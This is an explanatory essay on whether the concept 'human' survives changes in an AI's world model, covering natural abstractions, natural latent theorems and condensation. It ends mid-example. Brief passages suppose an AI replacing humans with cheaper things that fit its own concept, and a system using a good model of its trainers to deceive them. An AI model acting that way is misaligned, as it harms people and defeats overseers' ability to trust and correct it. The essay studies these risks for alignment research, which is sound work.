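# Is "human" a natural abstraction that survives changes in an AI's world model?

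## What does it mean to call "human" a natural abstraction?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different learners in the same environment will end up with roughly the same concepts, because some ways of summarising that environment are far more useful than others. The independent AI researcher John Wentworth proposed it in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The hypothesis matters for AI safety because people want to instruct AI systems to protect humans, obey them or leave them in charge. A system can follow such an instruction only through its own concept of "human", which may change as the system learns more about the world.

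### Summaries of a complicated world

A system that makes predictions needs a *world model*, often called an *ontology*, which is the set of entities, variables and relations it uses to work out what will happen. No world model can track everything. A gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but an engineer can predict what the rest of the gearbox will do from just the angle the gear has turned. An *abstraction* is a summary like this angle, which discards most of the information about a thing and keeps what matters for predicting other things.

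Write X for the state of every atom in the gear, Y for the state of some distant part of the machine, and f(X) for the gear's angle. Then, to a good approximation,

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

Someone who knows a gear's angle can't predict the rest of the machine any better by learning where each of the gear's atoms is. McDougall (2021), in *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, points out that this summary is computed from the gear alone. The same angle can therefore be used to predict the next gear, the output shaft and whatever the shaft drives. But a summary that works for some questions won't work for all of them. An astronomer can treat a star as a point mass when calculating a planet's orbit, but needs to know the star's chemistry to predict whether it will explode.

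Most details of a thing don't affect anything far away, which Wentworth attributes to noise and chaos. In a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he used the example of billiard balls. Each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty about a ball's direction, so a nanometre's error at the start soon makes the balls' positions unpredictable. But if the balls bounce without loss, their total energy stays the same however long they roll. Gas molecules in a box behave similarly, so an observer can learn nearly everything about the gas that matters elsewhere from a few quantities, such as temperature and volume.

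People infer the temperature of a gas from a column of mercury or the needle of a pressure gauge, and a single temperature explains both readings. A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity, like this temperature, that a model includes to explain the observed data. "Human" can play this role in a system that receives only pixels, sound or text. The system's model can include a person to explain a face, a voice or a line of dialogue.

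World models also change. A *refinement* is a change that improves prediction, whether it comes from more training, more capacity or a new theory. Some refinements leave a concept's *extension*, the set of things it applies to, unchanged. As Wentworth remarks, when people first put wood under a microscope and found cells, they learned a new fact about trees and did not conclude that trees were something else.

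Whales are a harder case. Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, observed that old texts class whales as fish and modern biologists do not, and asked whether people had simply been using the wrong abstraction. Wentworth thought not, because a whale sits at the edge of the cluster of things called fish and also belongs to the cluster of mammals. Once biologists could read genetic code, descent became the better way to sort animals for most of their purposes, though for studying body shape it is still more useful to think of a whale as a fish. Typical fish were therefore still classed as fish after this refinement, while whales, at the edge of the cluster, were reclassified, and how best to class them still depends partly on what one wants to predict.

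### The hypothesis and its parts

McDougall sets out three sub-claims. *Abstractability* is the claim that the physical world allows good summaries, in that describing the information about a system that is relevant far away takes far fewer numbers than describing the whole system. *Human-compatibility* is the claim that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. *Convergence* is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures will come to use them. Wentworth treats the first two as empirical. He hopes to settle much of convergence by proof, and he and David Lorell have since proved theorems about when a concept carries over from one world model to another.

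The basic argument for convergence is that different minds need to predict similar things. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse can foresee effects from the cat's position and direction, but none from the movement of each hair. Most other creatures with an interest in the cat would also have reason to track its position and direction, whatever their goals.

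That argument could still allow endless slight variants of a concept. A learner might track a gear's rotation speed ω and temperature T, or only a mixture aω + bT, and varying a and b gives a continuous family of summaries. Wentworth also claims, in a point the review lists separately, that the abstractions minds actually use are approximately discrete. On this view, no natural concept is arbitrarily close to "tree" yet different from it. If that holds for "human", an AI's designers need only specify the concept roughly, because no other natural concept is close enough to be confused with it.

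Wentworth's favourite evidence for this is how quickly children learn words. There are 2^(2^n) possible rules for sorting n-bit images into apples and non-apples, and a learner would need about 2^n labelled examples to find the right one by brute force. This is impossible when n is around a million. Children need only one or two examples, so they must start with a strong sense of which groupings are likely to have names. This is good evidence that people share a small stock of likely concepts. It is weaker evidence about machines, because children have brains much like those of the adults teaching them. Agreement on ordinary apples is also weak evidence of agreement on odd ones.

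In a comment on Wentworth's post, John Maxwell distinguished two hypotheses about how many natural abstractions there are. Under the *unique abstraction hypothesis*, there is one natural way to divide a given subject into concepts, and people and AI systems will both find it. Under the *useful abstraction hypothesis*, there are several good ways, but few enough that a system that learns many of them will probably learn ours. Maxwell believed only the second, weaker hypothesis, partly because rival schools persist within a single science. He was still hopeful about alignment, but on his view someone would also have to check which of the system's concepts matches the human one.

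Differences between cultures seem to favour Maxwell. Traditional Polynesian navigators plot a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, reports that some anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, although sometimes it doesn't exist. Wentworth replied to such examples by conceding that needs and values help determine which abstractions a mind picks up, but he denied that they determine which ones are available. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but would soon recognise it once they saw it. As McDougall says, such cases are much stronger evidence against a unique set of abstractions than against a small set of useful ones.

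AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, notes that a few distinct natural abstractions might correspond to a single concept that people use. Under the modest version, "human" could be such a concept. Belonging to the human species and having a certain kind of mind currently pick out nearly the same beings. A learner could hold both as separate natural concepts, and it could not tell from the English word "human" which one its designers meant.

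### What proponents have said about "human"

The sources say little directly about whether "human" is a natural abstraction. McDougall writes that it "seems safe to say" that it is, and adds that the object "humans" contains all the relevant information about human values. The essay gives evidence that neural networks represent trees simply, sometimes with a single neuron, but gives no similar evidence for humans. Wentworth names "trees, cars, or other humans" as examples of the abstract things people care about, in contrast to quantum states, and also treats the human case as obvious.

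Both are more careful about human values. McDougall credited Wentworth with a probability of about 70% that systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of those values. Wentworth replied in a comment that the figure was instead his probability that the hypothesis is true and that the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions. By then he put this at 85% or more. He was less certain that the values themselves are natural, mainly because they can differ so much between distant cultures. Other humans are among the things people care about, so his confidence extends to "human" as an input. But if deciding who counts as human is partly a value judgement, some of his doubt applies to that concept too.

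McDougall also discusses the psychologist Richard Nisbett's argument that a sharp Western distinction between "human" and "animal" made evolution hard to accept in the West, while East Asian thinkers, who had never placed humans outside the animal world, accepted it more readily. McDougall answers that "human" may be a natural abstraction even though the sharp distinction was not, because people drew it before they had the concept of evolution. This defence is reasonable, but it means accepting that a whole culture can use the word "human" fluently and still be mistaken about what separates humans from everything else.

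*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (Del Rivo, 2024) argues more explicitly for stability. Del Rivo expects AI systems to outgrow our theoretical concepts but keep our perceptual ones, including "people", and observes that we have replaced the ancient Greeks' physics but barely changed their concept of a dog. Once a system can reliably identify what people call a dog, there may be no better way to predict what they will call a dog than to use the features they use. This argument works as long as the system is trying to predict human classifications. A system that sorts beings to predict something else, such as their behaviour or biology, doesn't have this reason to keep using our features.

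### Why an instruction depends on the concept

An AI system can aim at humans only through whatever stands for them in its world model. Wentworth made this point on AXRP using a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. He argued that the inputs to such a function must be variables in a model of the world rather than the world itself, since the world consisted of quantum fields long before anyone's model contained them, and people still wanted things. An instruction to keep humans safe therefore becomes a goal about the value of some variable inside the system, and it does what its author intended only if that variable tracks the right beings.

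Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, imagines a very powerful system whose concepts are so foreign that "human" has no faithful translation into them. If told to keep humans around, the system would keep whatever fits its own version of the concept, and might replace us with things that use fewer resources and that we would not call human. Wentworth admits that this version is oversimplified. In such a world, he would expect a translation to exist but to be very long in the system's internal language, so that designers would lack the precision to install it. He gives a 10 to 20% probability to the view, which he attributes to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that AI concepts will be alien in the places that matter.

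A concept that fits today could also stop fitting later. Del Rivo imagines a system with well-specified safety properties that revises its world model and stops believing in human beings as a class of thing. Alignment researchers call this kind of change an ontological crisis. Del Rivo does not claim to know how much of a problem it will be in practice.

### Four claims that can come apart

An AI safety plan that relies on "human" being a natural abstraction depends on four claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

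For "human" to be a natural abstraction, different learners must converge on the concept, and whether they do depends a good deal on what they have in common. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. Only the first acquires a concept of blue. Defenders of the hypothesis would probably blame the camera, which makes it hard to say what evidence could count against them. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay, accepts that AI systems often arrive at human-like concepts and attributes this to similar data and training pressures, much as sharks and dolphins arrived at similar bodies. On that account, convergence is real but may fail for a system built or trained differently. Systems trained on human writing and photographs will almost certainly have some concept of "human", but that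 tells us very little about systems trained on other data.

The concept must also survive as a single learner refines its world model over time. Every system in one generation could share a concept that every system in the next abandons. McDougall reproduces a curve drawn by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah that shows roughly this pattern. As models grow stronger, their concepts first become confused, then become more like ours, and finally drift beyond ours. Only a very strong form of the hypothesis would remove that final drift in some cases. McDougall thinks that form is quite unlikely, especially for subjects that humans have little experience of, though humans do have plenty of experience of other humans.

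Wentworth thinks of concepts as clusters, and a cluster can have a well-defined centre and directions of variation without having an edge. Two learners could agree exactly on the average human and on how humans vary, yet disagree about whether a digital emulation of a human brain is human. The hypothesis as he states it allows this. But an AI instructed not to harm humans has to decide whether each case counts as human, and if it optimises hard, it may seek out unusual cases. The same 2026 essay describes image classifiers that agreed with people on ordinary photographs. That agreement gave no warning that the classifiers would confidently label an apple as a toaster after someone added a barely visible pattern to the picture.

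Finally, a system that has the concept must use it in its goals, since it can know what a human is without caring about any. McDougall considers a scheme in which one model learns a simple representation of human values from raw data and a second model, trained on human feedback, learns to use it. The second model may do better in training by representing what people *say* about their values, since that is what the feedback consists of. Wentworth gave the scheme a 10 to 20% chance of working even if the representation exists. McDougall adds that a natural concept gives training an easier target but could also help a system deceive its trainers, because deception requires a good model of what they want and a natural concept makes that model easier to acquire.

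## When is a concept guaranteed to carry over into a new world model?

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a partial mathematical answer to whether a concept survives refinement. It considers two agents whose world models make the same predictions but may contain entirely different latent variables. It proves that the first agent can be certain of recovering its latent from the second agent's model if the latent meets two conditions, and that there is no such guarantee otherwise. If the two agents are one AI system before and after a refinement, these are the conditions under which an old concept is sure to be recoverable from the new model.

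### Mediation and redundancy

The two agents, Alice and Bob, are Bayesian, meaning that they describe the world with probabilities and revise these as evidence arrives. Both model the same two observables, X1 and X2, which might be the detailed states of two separate regions of a gas. They assign the same probability to every combination of values, but Alice explains the observables with a latent A and Bob with a latent B. Agreement on predictions alone does little to make A and B alike. Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions with radically different internal structures, a problem popularised by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

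Wentworth and Lorell also require each latent to explain everything that connects the two observables. This is *mediation*. A latent L mediates between X1 and X2 if they are independent given L:

P(X1, X2 | L) = P(X1 | L) P(X2 | L).

For example, early rolls of a die with an unknown bias help you predict later ones, but only because they are evidence about the bias. Once you know the bias, the early rolls don't improve your predictions.

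*Redundancy* requires each observable to be enough on its own to fix the latent. In other words, there are functions f1 and f2 such that

L = f1(X1) = f2(X2).

You can tell a bicycle's colour from any small patch of a picture of its frame, so the colour is redundant across the patches.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. A complete copy of X1 and X2 is a mediator, because it leaves nothing uncertain. A constant is redundant, because you can work it out from anything. A *natural latent* has to meet both conditions, so it must contain enough information to explain the connection between the observables, but only information that each of them also contains. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close. Any sizeable region gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one region from those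 in another.

Real cases nearly always meet the mediation and redundancy conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The redundancy error is the larger of H(L | X1) and H(L | X2). The *conditional entropy* H(L | X1) is the average number of bits someone who knows X1 would still need to specify L. The mediation error is a *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average number of extra bits needed to describe data using the wrong probability distribution. Here it equals the information X1 provides about X2 to someone who already knows L.

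### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

Suppose M mediates between X1 and X2, and R is redundant across them. The first theorem is that R must be a function of M.

In the exact case, X1 and X2 are independent given any value of M, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are too. But both equal R, so they always match. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies. R therefore has a single value for each value of M, which makes it a function of M.

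In the approximate case, the theorem gives

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is M's mediation error and ε_red is R's redundancy error. Small failures of the conditions therefore produce only a small failure of the conclusion.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias Carol considers equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch's median is only approximately redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same median but can differ when the coin is close to fair. Summing over all 1,001 × 1,001 possible pairs of head counts gives a redundancy error of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the first batch's median to within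 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. A more careful count halves this bound, because the first batch determines its own median perfectly and only the second batch contributes error.

We can check this figure with a rough estimate. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03. The median is therefore substantially uncertain only when the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53, which is 6% of the range. The uncertainty there is roughly one bit, so it averages about 0.06 bits over the whole range.

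This also shows that an error can be small on average but large in some cases. The bias determines the median almost perfectly for most coins, but it is little better than a guess for coins near the boundary. If someone started handing Carol mostly near-fair coins, the two concepts would disagree much more often, and she could not have predicted how often from the original 0.058 bits.

"Approximately determines" here means low conditional entropy, and a footnote to *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether that implies some function gives the right answer with high probability. It does for latents with discrete values, because a standard inequality limits the best guess's probability of error to half the conditional entropy in bits. Someone who knew the coin's bias could therefore name the first batch's median correctly at least 97% of the time.

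### Why the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient

The main theorem is that if Alice's latent A is natural and Bob's latent B is a mediator, then A is a function of B. This holds because every natural latent is redundant, and a redundant latent is a function of any mediator. Two natural latents over the same observables are therefore functions of each other, so they contain the same information.

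For the converse, suppose A is a mediator and Alice wants a guarantee that holds for every latent Bob might use. Bob could use X1 itself, which is allowed because someone who already knows X1 can't learn anything more about it from X2. Alice's guarantee must cover this case, so A has to be a function of X1. Bob could also use X2, so A has to be a function of X2 as well. These two requirements are the redundancy condition, so A is a natural latent.

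Without the assumption that A is a mediator, Alice could use a constant, which is a function of anything Bob might choose but gives her no information about the world.

The conditions are necessary only for a guarantee that holds for every possible Bob. A concept that fails them, and so isn't a natural latent, may still appear in a particular Bob's model, for instance because he learned from similar data.

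### One AI system before and after refinement

Now let Alice be an AI system with its old world model and Bob the same system with its new one. Wentworth and Lorell apply their result similarly to scientific theories. General relativity has to reproduce Newtonian gravity where Newton's predictions were right, and a scientist who builds a theory from natural latents can expect its concepts to be recoverable from whatever theory replaces it. How widely the result applies depends on several conditions.

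The old and new models must make the same predictions about X1 and X2. A refinement by definition improves prediction, but X1 and X2 need not be everything the system observes, so the improvement can be in predictions about other things. When people first saw the cells in wood, they could predict many new things about what a microscope would show, while their predictions about trunks and leaves seen from across a field stayed much the same. A concept that was natural over those everyday observations would have carried over. The theorem gives no such guarantee for a concept whose observables the new model predicts better.

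Nearly identical predictions don't, in general, guarantee that a concept carries over. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample with a communication channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost sure that the channel works and copies the input X1 to the output X2. The other is almost sure that it is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so the KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, tiny compared with the million bits sent. Yet the whole message is a natural latent for the first agent, while the second agent's natural latent is empty. Both latents satisfy the conditions for a natural latent to within roughly a billionth of a bit.

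So the theorems tolerate small errors in mediation and redundancy but not, in general, small differences in prediction. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls this the main remaining loophole. It adds that the two agents could in principle settle their disagreement by experiment, since they expect different results. In the channel example, one test message would be enough. But for a single system that is learning, the experiment is itself the refinement of its world model. Fifty bits is about six typed characters, and evidence of that size could move the system from one set of concepts to a completely different set. One commenter on the counterexample thought this was appropriate, because a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists divide the brain into parts.

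One partial repair is to build each agent's latent by *resampling*, drawing new values for the observables from the agent's own probabilities. In the channel example, the resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they carry about the observables, but the agents now agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of the latent would imply. A general bound of this kind exists, though it gets worse as the number of variables grows.

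The two models must also divide the world into the same parts. For example, the bias of a die rolled 1,000 times is approximately redundant if the observables are two batches of 500 rolls, but not if each roll is a separate observable, because a single roll gives very little information about the bias. *Natural Abstractions*, the review of Wentworth's programme by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, criticised his earlier definitions for depending on the choice of variables in this way. Wentworth replied that physics supplies a strongly preferred division, because causes act locally and no sensible learner would use variables that mix five distant patches of space. One of the reviewers was not persuaded. Physicists often describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it, which is a reasonable description that mixes the positions of all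 the particles. Locality probably rules out the strangest divisions, but it still leaves more than one.

A natural latent must also exist. With two observables, an exact one exists only if some function of X1 always equals some function of X2, and the observables are independent once you know that shared value. Few real pairs are so tidy. An approximate natural latent always exists in a trivial sense, as Harwood, a researcher who has worked on the theory with Jeremy Gillen, points out. You can copy one observable, which works well if the two are nearly identical, or use a constant, which works well if they are nearly unrelated. The better of these has an error of at most

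min[I(X1; X2), H(X1 | X2), H(X2 | X1)],

where I(X1; X2) is the information the observables share. A proposed natural latent is interesting only if it does clearly better than this. In one family of simple distributions that Harwood and Gillen tested, the best latent computable from the observables did hardly any better. Whether "human" meets the conditions over any useful pair of observables is a separate question, which the theorems can't answer.

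If all of this holds, the old concept is a function of the new latents, but that function may be extremely complicated. For example, if the new model stored the temperature of a gas in encrypted form along with the key, the temperature would still be a function of what it stored. Conditional entropy measures missing information and doesn't limit how long the translation is or how hard it is to compute. Wentworth's theorem is therefore compatible with his own version of the pessimistic scenario, in which "human" has a translation into the AI's concepts but an impractically long one.

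The new model also doesn't have to use the old concept. Bob's permitted latents include X1 itself, so a system that stores raw observations and has no concepts satisfies the theorem. The old concept can be recovered from those observations, but the system need not ever recover it. Wentworth and Lorell do give reasons to expect systems to represent the concept itself. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so representing it helps a system with limited capacity to pass information from one place to another. It is also the largest redundant latent, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on any single input. These arguments about what learning tends to produce are plausible, but they aren't part of the proof.

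### The withdrawn proof and its replacement

The redundancy condition above requires each observable to reveal the latent's actual value. Latents that meet it are called *deterministic*. A weaker, *stochastic* version requires only that, once you know one observable, the other gives no further information about the latent, even if you are still uncertain of its value. For example, a natural latent combined with a random coin toss meets the stochastic condition, although no observable reveals how the coin landed.

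In the online version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell explain that their earlier paper used stochastic latents and had to attach an ugly caveat to every result. They felt free to switch to deterministic ones because they believed they had proved that they would lose nothing. In their August 2025 post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, they argued that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists with an error at most about nine times as large.

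The argument depended on a lemma in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which concerns replacing an approximately redundant latent with a fresh sample drawn using only X2. The new latent satisfies one half of the stochastic redundancy condition perfectly, and the lemma was supposed to show that the error on the other half stays small. Its proof scaled all the errors down towards zero and then used an approximation that works for small differences. Gillen and Harwood noticed that the scaling shrank some of the probabilities as fast as the differences between them, so the approximation never became accurate. They also found a counterexample, and further examples showed that the error could grow without limit relative to the original error. At one point Wentworth and Lorell thought the flaw was more than 80% likely to be fatal to a large part of their theory.

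The problem turned out to be less serious than it had seemed. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved a version of the lemma with a different measure of error, but that measure doesn't match the one used in the rest of the theory. Gillen and Harwood kept looking for counterexamples to the larger claim and found none. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, they guessed that an automated theorem prover might settle the question within a year or two.

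In August 2026 Lorell published a proof that this guess was right. He produced it with the help of large language models and wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most a constant C times that of any stochastic latent. Lorell's first value for C was 1,771. Others soon lowered it to 96 and showed that it can't be lower than about 1.95.

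The generalisation is therefore settled, though the two main theorems don't depend on it because they deal with deterministic latents from the start. The size of C still matters in practice. If C is 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees only a deterministic latent with an error below 0.96 bits, which is no use for a yes-or-no concept that contains at most one bit. If the true value is close to 2, as numerical searches suggest, the same latent would guarantee an error of about 0.02 bits.

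### Objections to the programme

Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote their review in 2023, before natural latents had replaced Wentworth's earlier formulations, and some of their criticisms still apply more than others. They objected that his theorems concerned infinite limits, whereas real learners summarise finite systems. Wentworth agreed, and later admitted that the finite case had proved harder than he expected. The new framework largely resolves this objection. *Natural Latents: The Math* presents its handling of approximation as a major piece that was previously missing, and the coin example gives a definite bound from 2,000 flips.

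Another criticism was that the results didn't show how a system encodes its abstractions. Wentworth agreed with this too, and said it was the main thing he was working on. This remains a serious gap, because anyone who wants to point an AI's goals at an old concept has to find that concept in the new model, and a proof that the model contains the information doesn't help much in locating it.

The reviewers also worried that a hypothesis Wentworth himself treated as mostly empirical had gone years without a major experiment. He answered that he had run small checks on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, but that it is easy to measure the wrong thing before the theory is clear. His answer has some merit, but it leaves the theory with little connection to the systems people are building. When a reader asked in 2025 about applications to AI safety, one of the two authors replied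 that he thought anyone trying to apply the work directly to large language models was probably deeply confused.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was harsher. He thought Wentworth had good intuitions and admired his willingness to tackle the whole alignment problem, but found his technical ideas oversold and underwhelming whenever he looked at them closely. Wentworth had conceded to the other reviewers that he had at least once been "overexcited" and claimed too much, when he treated natural abstractions as low-dimensional without a proof. Soares's complaint predates the current theorems, which are correct, and the necessity result is stronger than one might have expected. But any argument that went straight from these theorems to the conclusion that an AI's concepts will stay usable would still be oversold.

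### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, approaches the same problem through data compression. Abram Demski introduced it to a wider audience in *Condensation*. In *Condensation and relevance*, he explains that both Eisenstat's theory and Wentworth's assume agreement about a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and try to derive agreement about abstract concepts. According to *Elementary condensation*, the theory claims that the question of which concepts are in the data has a right answer.

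A natural latent is a single variable over all the observables. Condensation allows many latents, each contributing to a subset of the observables, much as a library catalogue might list which books you need for each question. For any subset of the observables, the summed information in the latents that contribute to it can't be less than the information in the subset. A good condensation keeps that sum close to the minimum for every subset at once.

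A dataset might consist of points in four clusters, with the clusters arranged in two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones can describe the whole dataset efficiently, but it is inefficient for describing only the last few points, because it needs all the earlier ones to predict them. A model with one latent for each cluster's centre and one for each group's centre is efficient on almost any subset. Requiring efficiency on subsets as well as on the whole dataset separates the information into recognisable concepts.

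If two learners each find a perfect condensation, their concepts match in that each latent, together with the broader latents above it, is a function of the corresponding collection in the other model. Agreement between natural latents is a special case, in which one latent covers all the observables and the rest hold only the details peculiar to each observable. Condensation can therefore represent a hierarchy, such as a tree and its branches, that a single natural latent can't. But Eisenstat's result requires both learners to have organised their data well, whereas Wentworth and Lorell let Bob use any mediator, however badly organised.

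Perfect condensations are rare, so the imperfect cases matter most. *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat's 2026 survey of open problems, describes a looser standard called *almost perfect* condensation. If the latents in both models are also well separated, meaning that no two contribute to nearly the same observables, they should match one to one. Otherwise, each latent in one model still follows from a small set of latents in the other. In Eisenstat's example, two learners summarise the same random walk, a path made of many random steps, by recording its position at different points. No summary in one model corresponds to exactly one in the other, but a few from one model are enough to estimate any summary in the other with reasonable confidence.

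Eisenstat acknowledges that this covers little so far. His clearest example of an almost perfect condensation uses sums of biased dice rolls, and he would like less artificial examples. Pictures of ordinary scenes may not qualify. To locate a tree you need to see enough of it, but its branches are also part of what you see, and information about the two is easy to separate only if the tree is much larger than the branches. For a system that refines its world model, the few-to-one result may be the more realistic of the two. The system might have no single new concept that replaces an old one, but it could still recover the old one by combining several new concepts.

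## Does "human" meet the conditions for carrying over?

"Human" comes close to meeting the redundancy condition, because many different observations of a person are each enough to show that the person is human. It does much worse on mediation, because people also differ in sex, age, ancestry and culture, and these differences leave observations of the same person correlated even after the system knows the person is human. Both conclusions depend on what the system can observe and which beings it expects to meet.

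### Several views of one being

In *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with dogs. You can tell an animal is a dog from its face, fur, bark or genome, and many of these properties should become nearly independent once you know it is a dog.

The same is true of humans. A photograph of a face, an X-ray of a hand, a sequenced genome or a few minutes of conversation is each enough to distinguish a typical human from any other animal almost without error. Knowing that an animal is human also explains much of the correlation between these observations. For example, chins and grammatical speech nearly always go together across all animals, but among humans, whether someone has a chin is almost unrelated to whether they can speak.

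"Human" also passes an informal test that Wentworth proposed on AXRP. If a word has no natural abstraction behind it, he expects people who use it to keep confusing each other, because each has a slightly different concept. People rarely confuse each other when they talk about how many humans are in a room.

But the redundancy can't be exact. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) explains why with a construction from the information theorists Gács and Körner. The construction has a dot for every possible genome and every possible face, and a line between any genome and face that could belong to the same animal. If the genome and the face each determine a concept with certainty, that concept must have the same value at both ends of every line, and so throughout any connected group of dots. If a chain of possible animals connects humans to chimpanzees, no such concept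 can separate them. Evolution produced a chain like this, in which each generation closely resembled its parents.

Noise has the same effect. Suppose one observable is a fair coin toss and the other copies it, except that 1% of the time a fresh toss replaces the copy. The two share 0.955 bits of information, but any variable that can be determined with certainty from either one alone contains no information. "Human" can therefore be at most an approximate natural latent, which is all the theorems require.

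Mediation is a bigger problem. Suppose the two observables are an adult's genome and a recording of their voice. You can usually tell the person's sex from either one, so the two remain correlated even when you know the person is human. If you could always tell, and half of all humans were female, this would leave one bit of unexplained correlation per human. In a sample where half the beings were human, the mediation error would be at least half a bit, while the concept itself contains only one bit. Age similarly connects a face with a voice, ancestry a genome with a face, and culture a person's language with their manners.

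A richer latent could include these things as well. Adding sex costs little, because both views already show it. Age is harder, because a face and a voice each give only a rough estimate, so neither view would be enough to fix a latent that included exact age. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) derives an identity for this trade-off that holds for any latent L and any two observables:

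I(L; X2 | X1) + I(L; X1 | X2) = [I(L; X1, X2) − I(X1; X2)] + I(X1; X2 | L).

The left side adds up the information each view gives about L beyond what the other view gives, so it measures how far redundancy fails. The last term is the mediation error. The bracket is the information L contains about the two views together, minus the information the views share with each other. Adding detail to a concept can shrink the mediation error, but it also tends to enlarge the bracket.

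The trade-off has an exact solution when two observables have a joint normal distribution. If L explains their correlation completely, each term on the left approaches half a bit as the observables become nearly identical. The best compromise for such observables leaves every error at about a fifth of a bit. The identity also applies to faces and genomes, but these figures don't, because faces and genomes aren't normally distributed.

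Although "human" fails the mediation condition, any new model that explains why human faces go with human genomes will still contain enough information to tell who is human. This is because a redundant latent is a function of any mediator, whether or not it is a mediator itself. But "primate" and "woman" are nearly redundant too, so they are just as recoverable. If a natural latent exists over faces and genomes, it is the most detailed concept that both reveal, which is closer to "woman of Norwegian descent" than to "human".

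One possible fix is to treat some of these differences as background information. Wentworth and Lorell allow latents that are natural only given such a background, as when someone tracks a chair's position and takes its temperature and vibrations as given. "Human" does better on mediation if sex and age are already known, since other animals have those too. This doesn't work for culture, because once you know that a being was brought up speaking Portuguese, learning that it is human tells you nothing more.

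### An organism, a person and a kind

A single object can have several natural latents, depending on what counts as its parts. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the example of a wooden chair. If you divide the chair into pieces at one moment, the natural latent is its position and orientation, which you can work out from any piece. If you compare the whole chair at different times, the natural latent is its shape. The same method gives at least three different concepts when applied to a human being.

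Nearly all the cells in one body contain the same genome, so a cheek sample identifies it about as well as a liver sample. The genome also explains much of what distant cells have in common. The resulting latent is roughly an *organism*, though it doesn't distinguish identical twins and excludes gut bacteria.

The parts can't be too small. One commenter observed that a single atom from a dog could just as well come from a cat or an elephant. One of the two authors agreed that requiring every atom to reveal the dog is too strict, and suggested a condition on random subsets of perhaps 2% of the atoms. The obvious version of this condition fails because a message can be encoded so that any 2% of the variables reveal it while any single variable reveals nothing.

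The latent that connects observations of one individual at different times is a *continuing person*, whose genome, memories, habits and native language all last for decades. We could identify that person from blood samples or from conversations, and the two methods would agree for everyone alive today. They would disagree about an emulation of someone's brain, which would keep the memories and habits but have no blood.

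The last comparison is between different members of a population. One individual is a poor guide to its species' general properties, since any particular dog might have three legs. So Wentworth and Lorell compare large random sets of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs, each of which gives a good estimate of what dogs are like. They have to choose the sets with some care, because close relatives resemble each other in ways that the general properties of dogs don't explain. The latent over these sets is a *kind*.

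This is the most favourable setting for "human". Differences in sex, age and ancestry no longer count as failures of mediation, because every large random sample of people contains a similar mix, which the latent can describe. People can also use such a latent without knowing its value. They talked about dogs for thousands of years without knowing any of the typical dog genome, which is about 1.2 gigabytes. When biologists sequenced the human genome, they filled in part of a concept that people already had.

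But a description of humans in general doesn't settle whether a particular being is human. To judge that, a system needs a latent over the being's own properties, and the properties it uses may depend on the system's position. In the AXRP interview, Filan imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Wentworth agreed that the natural abstraction would differ between the two beams. Similarly, a surgeon learns mostly about a person's body, while a pen friend learns mostly about the same person's mind.

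### Two concepts that pass for one

Two such concepts could look like one and then separate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let G be "is an organism of human descent" and M be "has a human-type mind". Of 1,000 objects, 500 have G. One of those 500 (0.2%) lacks M, perhaps because an injury permanently ended all consciousness. None of the other 500 objects has M.

Write h(p) for the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p. Then

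H(M | G) = ½ h(0.002) + ½ h(0) ≈ 0.01 bits.

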